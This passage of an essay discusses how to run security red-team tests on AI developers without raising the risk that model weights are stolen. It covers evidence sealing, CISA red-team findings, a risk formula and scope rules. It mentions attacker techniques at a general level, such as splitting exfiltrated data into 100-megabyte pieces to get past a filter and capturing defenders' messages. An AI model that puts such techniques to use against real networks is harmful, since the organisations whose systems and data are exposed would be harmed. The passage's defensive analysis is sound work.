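| Both sides seal it and leave it with the developer | Open it if an agreed condition arises | A list of what the container holds |
| The agency receives only a yes-or-no result | Know whether the defences passed | The result |

The developer can host inspectors on its own premises, in a room with a computer that has no outside connection. The inspectors read the logs there, question the engineers and watch a tester repeat the attack. They leave their phones outside and write their notes on the developer's machine. Before the notes leave the building, the developer checks them for passwords, machine names and anything else that would help an intruder.

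This check gives the developer a chance to remove criticism as well as secrets. For example, the developer could black out "The testers reached the weights in nine days, and two of three alarms failed", which is damaging to it but of little use to a thief. The agreement should therefore list what the developer may black out, and let the inspectors say in their own words that something was removed and how serious they thought it was.

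Inspection on the developer's premises mainly protects against a break-in at the agency. It does less against a dishonest inspector, who can remember, for example, that the backup account can open the weight store and pass that on without a document.

**A joint seal.** If inspectors take nothing away, the developer could later change or delete the evidence. A seal makes this harder to hide. The following procedure is constructed:

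1. The developer replaces every password the testers captured, and both sides agree on which logs and reports to preserve.
2. They copy these to an encrypted drive, and the agency takes away only a hash of the contents.
3. They lock the drive in a container, and each side applies a numbered seal that breaks visibly if anyone opens it.
4. The container goes into a safe on the developer's premises, away from the network that the evidence describes.
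5. The agreement states when the container may be opened, for example after a failed retest or at the start of a formal investigation, and when both sides will destroy the drive.
6. If they open it, both sides attend, inspect the seals and compare the contents with the hash.

The seals reveal tampering with the container but don't prevent it. A developer with something to hide could claim it lost the drive in a fire. The agreement can discourage this by treating a missing container as a failed test. It should also settle who owns the contents, because a drive in the developer's safe might still count as a government record if an agency controls it.

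For some purposes, the government needs only a yes-or-no result, such as whether the testers reached the weights within ten working days without being stopped. If a private firm runs the test and the agency sees only the result, no official learns how the testers got in, so no official can leak it.

The agency and the developer have to settle the questions before the test, because an agency that could keep asking yes-or-no questions would soon learn the weak server's location, which it is not supposed to know. Each well-chosen question, such as "Is the weak server in the first half of the list?", halves the remaining possibilities, so ten answers are enough to pick out one server among 1,024.

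Someone also has to produce the answer honestly. The developer has a reason to report a pass, and so, to a lesser degree, does a testing firm that wants to be hired again. With an automated check, such as a hash challenge that a program marks as passed or failed, the agency doesn't have to take their word for it, but the agency and the developer both have to trust the program. A program written by the developer might always report that the defences held, and one written by the agency might record more than it shows. Both sides would need to read the code, build the program from it and confirm that this is the version running on the machine. The machine should connect only to what it is checking, and both sides should watch it being wiped afterwards.

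A yes-or-no verdict also can't help other developers, because it doesn't show what to repair. The government can address this by asking for a separate warning whenever a flaw in shared software caused the failure. The warning needs to identify the software and the repair, but not the company where the testers found the flaw or how they used it to reach the weights.

After a routine test, a government agency should need only the verdict and any necessary warnings. The rest of the evidence should stay sealed at the developer's premises, and inspectors would visit to examine it if the verdict was bad or the developer disputed it. An agency that insists on taking all the evidence away should explain which of its duties it cannot perform there. If the explanation is good, the agency should take only the logs relevant to that duty, after the developer has replaced the passwords in them.

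## When a test removes more risk than it adds

Even with precautions, whether a security test is worth running depends partly on how much risk it removes. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from CISA, whose red teams attack American organisations and occasionally publish the results. The organisations described here are not AI developers.

### What CISA's red teams found

The testers got into the network in all five tests below. CISA (2023), CISA (2024) and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describe the first three. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) describes the other two, which CISA ran at the same time.

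| Organisation tested | How far the testers got | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| One with mature security (2023 report) | Into the network, but not into two sensitive systems they wanted | Nothing, even when the testers tried to provoke a response |
| Federal agency (2024 report) | Control of the whole Windows network, then into a partner organisation | Scattered signs that nobody connected |
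| Infrastructure operator (2024 report) | Control of the Windows network and several sensitive systems, but not the industrial equipment | Much of the activity on Linux machines, little on Windows |
| Government body (2026 report) | Control of the Windows network, the targeted systems and cloud email | Nothing; staff dismissed a real alert as false |
| Water utility (2026 report) | Much the same, after the control team gave them a starting point | The first break-ins, and a later attempt to reach the control network |

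Defenders often had the warning they needed and didn't use it. At the federal agency, security software quarantined some of the testers' tools, but staff did not always read its alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange network behaviour without the security team knowing. The testers announced themselves after five months. At the government body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. Staff examined one set of real alerts but couldn't work out who owned the system involved or what it was for.

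The water utility did much better against similar attackers. Its staff isolated three phished computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*). WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits this to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting defenders act quickly, not to a bigger budget. Even so, the testers later reached every employee's cloud email.

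Two results are directly relevant to moving weights out of a network. At the federal agency, a bug in one of the testers' programs sent out eight gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. At the infrastructure operator, the testers tried to send out a gigabyte of invented data, and a filter apparently blocked it. The testers then split the data into 100-megabyte pieces and got all of it out. The defenders cut off the receiving address hours later.

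The tests led to some repairs. CISA reports that the federal agency removed more than 30% of its service accounts (accounts that programs use), rebuilt whole clusters of servers, and added new ways to detect and stop unusual outbound connections. The infrastructure operator's alert for new administrator accounts was off. The operator switched it on after the testers pointed this out, and it worked when the testers created another account. Nobody measured how much these changes reduced the chance of a real break-in. Coverage of the 2026 tests describes CISA's recommendations but not what the two organisations repaired.

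In the infrastructure operator's case, an earlier security exercise also appears to have created a risk. After their phishing failed, CISA's testers got in through a web shell that was already on one of the operator's servers. The defenders had not known about the web shell, which the control team thought was left over from the operator's vulnerability disclosure programme, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them. Anyone who found it could apparently have used it to get in, until CISA's test led the operator to close off that access.

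These five tests are not a representative sample, since CISA publishes few of its results. AI developers also have different networks and may spend more on security. But in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on weight theft, called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. CISA's results are good evidence that testers find routes defenders have missed, but they don't show how many such routes an AI developer has.

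### A simple comparison

Suppose a test lowers the yearly chance of theft by *d* for *T* years, and has a probability *q* of causing a theft itself. If the yearly chance without the test is *p*, the chance over the whole period is roughly T × p without the test and T × (p − d) + q with it. The test therefore reduces risk when:

T × d > q

This assumes that every theft does equal harm. It also adds up the yearly chances, which is accurate enough when they are small.

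Suppose, for illustration, that a test cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 4.5% for two years. The benefit is 2 × 0.5, or 1 percentage point. But if the testers copied the weights as proof, and the copy stays for seven years in a store with a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach, the copy adds 7 × 0.5, or 3.5 points. Overall, the test has made theft about 2.5 points more likely.

Without the copy, this part of *q* is zero. The test then reduces risk as long as its other dangers, such as dishonest testers, forgotten accounts and stolen reports, add up to less than 1 point.

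A developer can also calculate how effective the test would have to be. To make up for the seven-year copy, the test would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by more than 1.75 points, over a third of the original 5%. If the testers made no copy and the other dangers came to 0.2 points, a reduction of just over 0.1 points a year would be enough. A developer that can't estimate *d* precisely may still be able to judge which of these reductions is plausible.

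### What the comparison leaves out

Nobody knows the real probabilities. There is no public count of weight thefts from which to estimate *p*, and a list of repaired flaws doesn't show how many thefts the repairs will prevent.

Small chances of a leak also add up faster than people expect. Nevo imagined a chief executive who gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each one would never steal them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a theft is more likely than not. Nevo's 98% is a guess, but the same arithmetic applies to testers. If ten testers can read the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, that adds about 1 percentage point to *q* and cancels the whole benefit in the example.

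If nobody acts on the findings, *d* is zero and the test can only add risk. The infrastructure operator's security team had warned management about outdated software on a web server, and management accepted the risk. An outsider then exploited the flaw through the disclosure programme. After that, the team had enough support to install a protective filter, but they set it to detect attacks, not block them, and the flaw was still there when CISA's testers arrived.

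Slow repairs also reduce the benefit. The federal agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch after the testers reported the flaw, and someone published working attack code around that time. In the illustrative example, if repairs took the first six months of the two years, the benefit would fall from 1 point to 0.75.

The formula leaves out the benefit of discovering a real intruder during a test. CISA's team helped the federal agency distinguish the testers' activity from events that might have had another cause, including a real attacker. CISA also reports that an unknown third party exploited the web-server flaw, but doesn't specify whether this happened at the agency. Finding an intruder who hasn't yet reached the weights could be worth more than all the repairs that follow the test. If the weights have already been stolen, the developer can at least prepare for their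 misuse. But the developer could also search its logs for intruders without a test, so only part of this benefit is due to the test.

A theft caused by a test might do more harm than the thefts the test prevents. For example, the test might mainly stop criminals, while a copy of the weights at the testing firm might attract a foreign intelligence service. The developer would then have to multiply each side of the comparison by the harm from the theft. If the theft caused by the test would be five times as harmful as those it prevents, a *q* of 0.2 points counts as a full point, which removes the benefit in the example.

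It isn't obvious whether a criminal or a state would do more harm with stolen weights. Nevo pointed out that in a contest between countries, stolen weights lose value as better models appear, though the thief may still gain years. He worried more about someone using a model to do something terrible, which remains possible even after better models appear. A seven-year-old copy could therefore be of little interest to a state but still dangerous if a criminal had it.

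### What to leave out of a test

Rough estimates of what each step adds to *d* and to *q* are enough to rank many of the choices in a test. Copying the real weights should always be out of scope. It adds a lot to *q* and very little to *d*, since testers can use worthless data to check whether an attacker could get files out.

It is less clear that reading the defenders' email removes more risk than it adds. At the government body, CISA's testers read security staff's messages and recorded their keystrokes and screens to find out whether anyone had noticed the attack. A real intruder might do the same, so it is useful to know that it is possible. But the control team could have told the testers whether anyone had noticed, and a thief who obtained weeks of captured messages would learn a lot about an AI developer's defences. Testers can instead prove the access is possible by opening a single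 mailbox.

A developer might also want to exclude its partners' systems to avoid legal trouble. CISA's testers used the federal agency's connections to get into another organisation, and CISA says ordinary assessments rarely cover such routes. If a partner runs the developer's model on its own premises, the partner's network may be the easiest way to the weights, and excluding it could make the test much less useful. The developer should ask for the partner's written consent before deciding to exclude that network.

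### When to stop

Once the control team has confirmed that the testers' account can read the weights, the testers should stop before accessing them. Most of the repairs will concern how the testers got that far. Going further makes sense only if there is another barrier to test, such as a separate decryption key, and then a marker or a hash challenge is enough to show that they got past it.

Testers should pause earlier if they find a flaw that anyone on the internet could use to get in. CISA's testers immediately reported the web shell and the unpatched software at the infrastructure operator, then carried on with the test. That was reasonable there, but if a flaw leads towards model weights, the developer should close it before the test continues. The control team can then give the testers a machine with the access they lost.

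CISA did something similar at the water utility after the defenders shut its testers out. The defenders kept working as usual and later caught the testers again. At the infrastructure operator, the control team and the testers agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the testers and only report what they saw. This kept the test going, but the defenders would also have left alone a real intruder they mistook for a tester. A developer with weights on the network should have its defenders keep working as usual, as the utility's did.

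### When to postpone

The clearest reason to delay a test is that serious flaws from the last one remain unfixed. A new test would mostly confirm what the developer already knows, while giving more people access and producing another sensitive report. The exception is when management won't pay for repairs until it sees an attack succeed. Even then, a demonstration on a system without weights may be enough to persuade it.

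A developer should also wait if it suspects a real intruder is active, because the testers' activity would make the intruder harder to find. Poor logs are another good reason to wait. The federal agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, and hardware failures had left others incomplete. A developer with those logs could not reliably check what testers had done during a five-month exercise, or whether they had cleaned up afterward.

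Delaying a test also adds risk. In the example, a three-month delay keeps the developer's annual risk at 5% instead of 4.5% for that period, which adds about 0.13 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers *q* by more than that, as it might if the developer used the time to fix its logging. Poor security is a reason to wait only if the developer already knows what is wrong and hasn't fixed it.

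The best time to test a new computing cluster is before any weights arrive. The testers can attack the same machines, accounts and network rules, but the cluster contains no weights for them to leak. Before loading the weights, the developer still has to remove the testers' tools and replace the credentials they saw.

### Do weights need stricter rules?

Ordinary professional rules are arguably enough. Security testers already work on hospital records, which nobody can make secret again after a leak, and on power and water systems, where a mistake could endanger lives. Under existing standards, testers should show proof of access instead of taking the most sensitive data, and remove their tools afterwards. The forgotten web shell was probably a failure to follow such rules, and more rules might not have helped. Strict rules also slow tests and may put off good firms, so the developer would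 find fewer flaws.

AI developers may need stricter rules for security tests than other organizations do, because a leak of weights is irreversible and thieves can train away the model's built-in refusals, as Nevo explained. In the infrastructure operator's test, for example, CISA's team kept all its assessment data on command-and-control servers hosted by several cloud companies. The team encrypted the data in transit and put the stored data behind a login that required more than a password, but an AI developer might not want details of a route to its weights stored there at all.

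The theft of model weights can't be undone, but that is not a reason to test less, because the thefts a test prevents would be just as permanent as one it caused. However, the ordinary rules for testing rely partly on repairing mistakes afterwards, so they have to be stricter wherever one mistake could release the weights. This matters most for copies of the weights, accounts that can read them, and exceptions to the egress limit. For the rest of the test, a developer would probably gain more from checking that testers follow the ordinary rules than from writing new ones.
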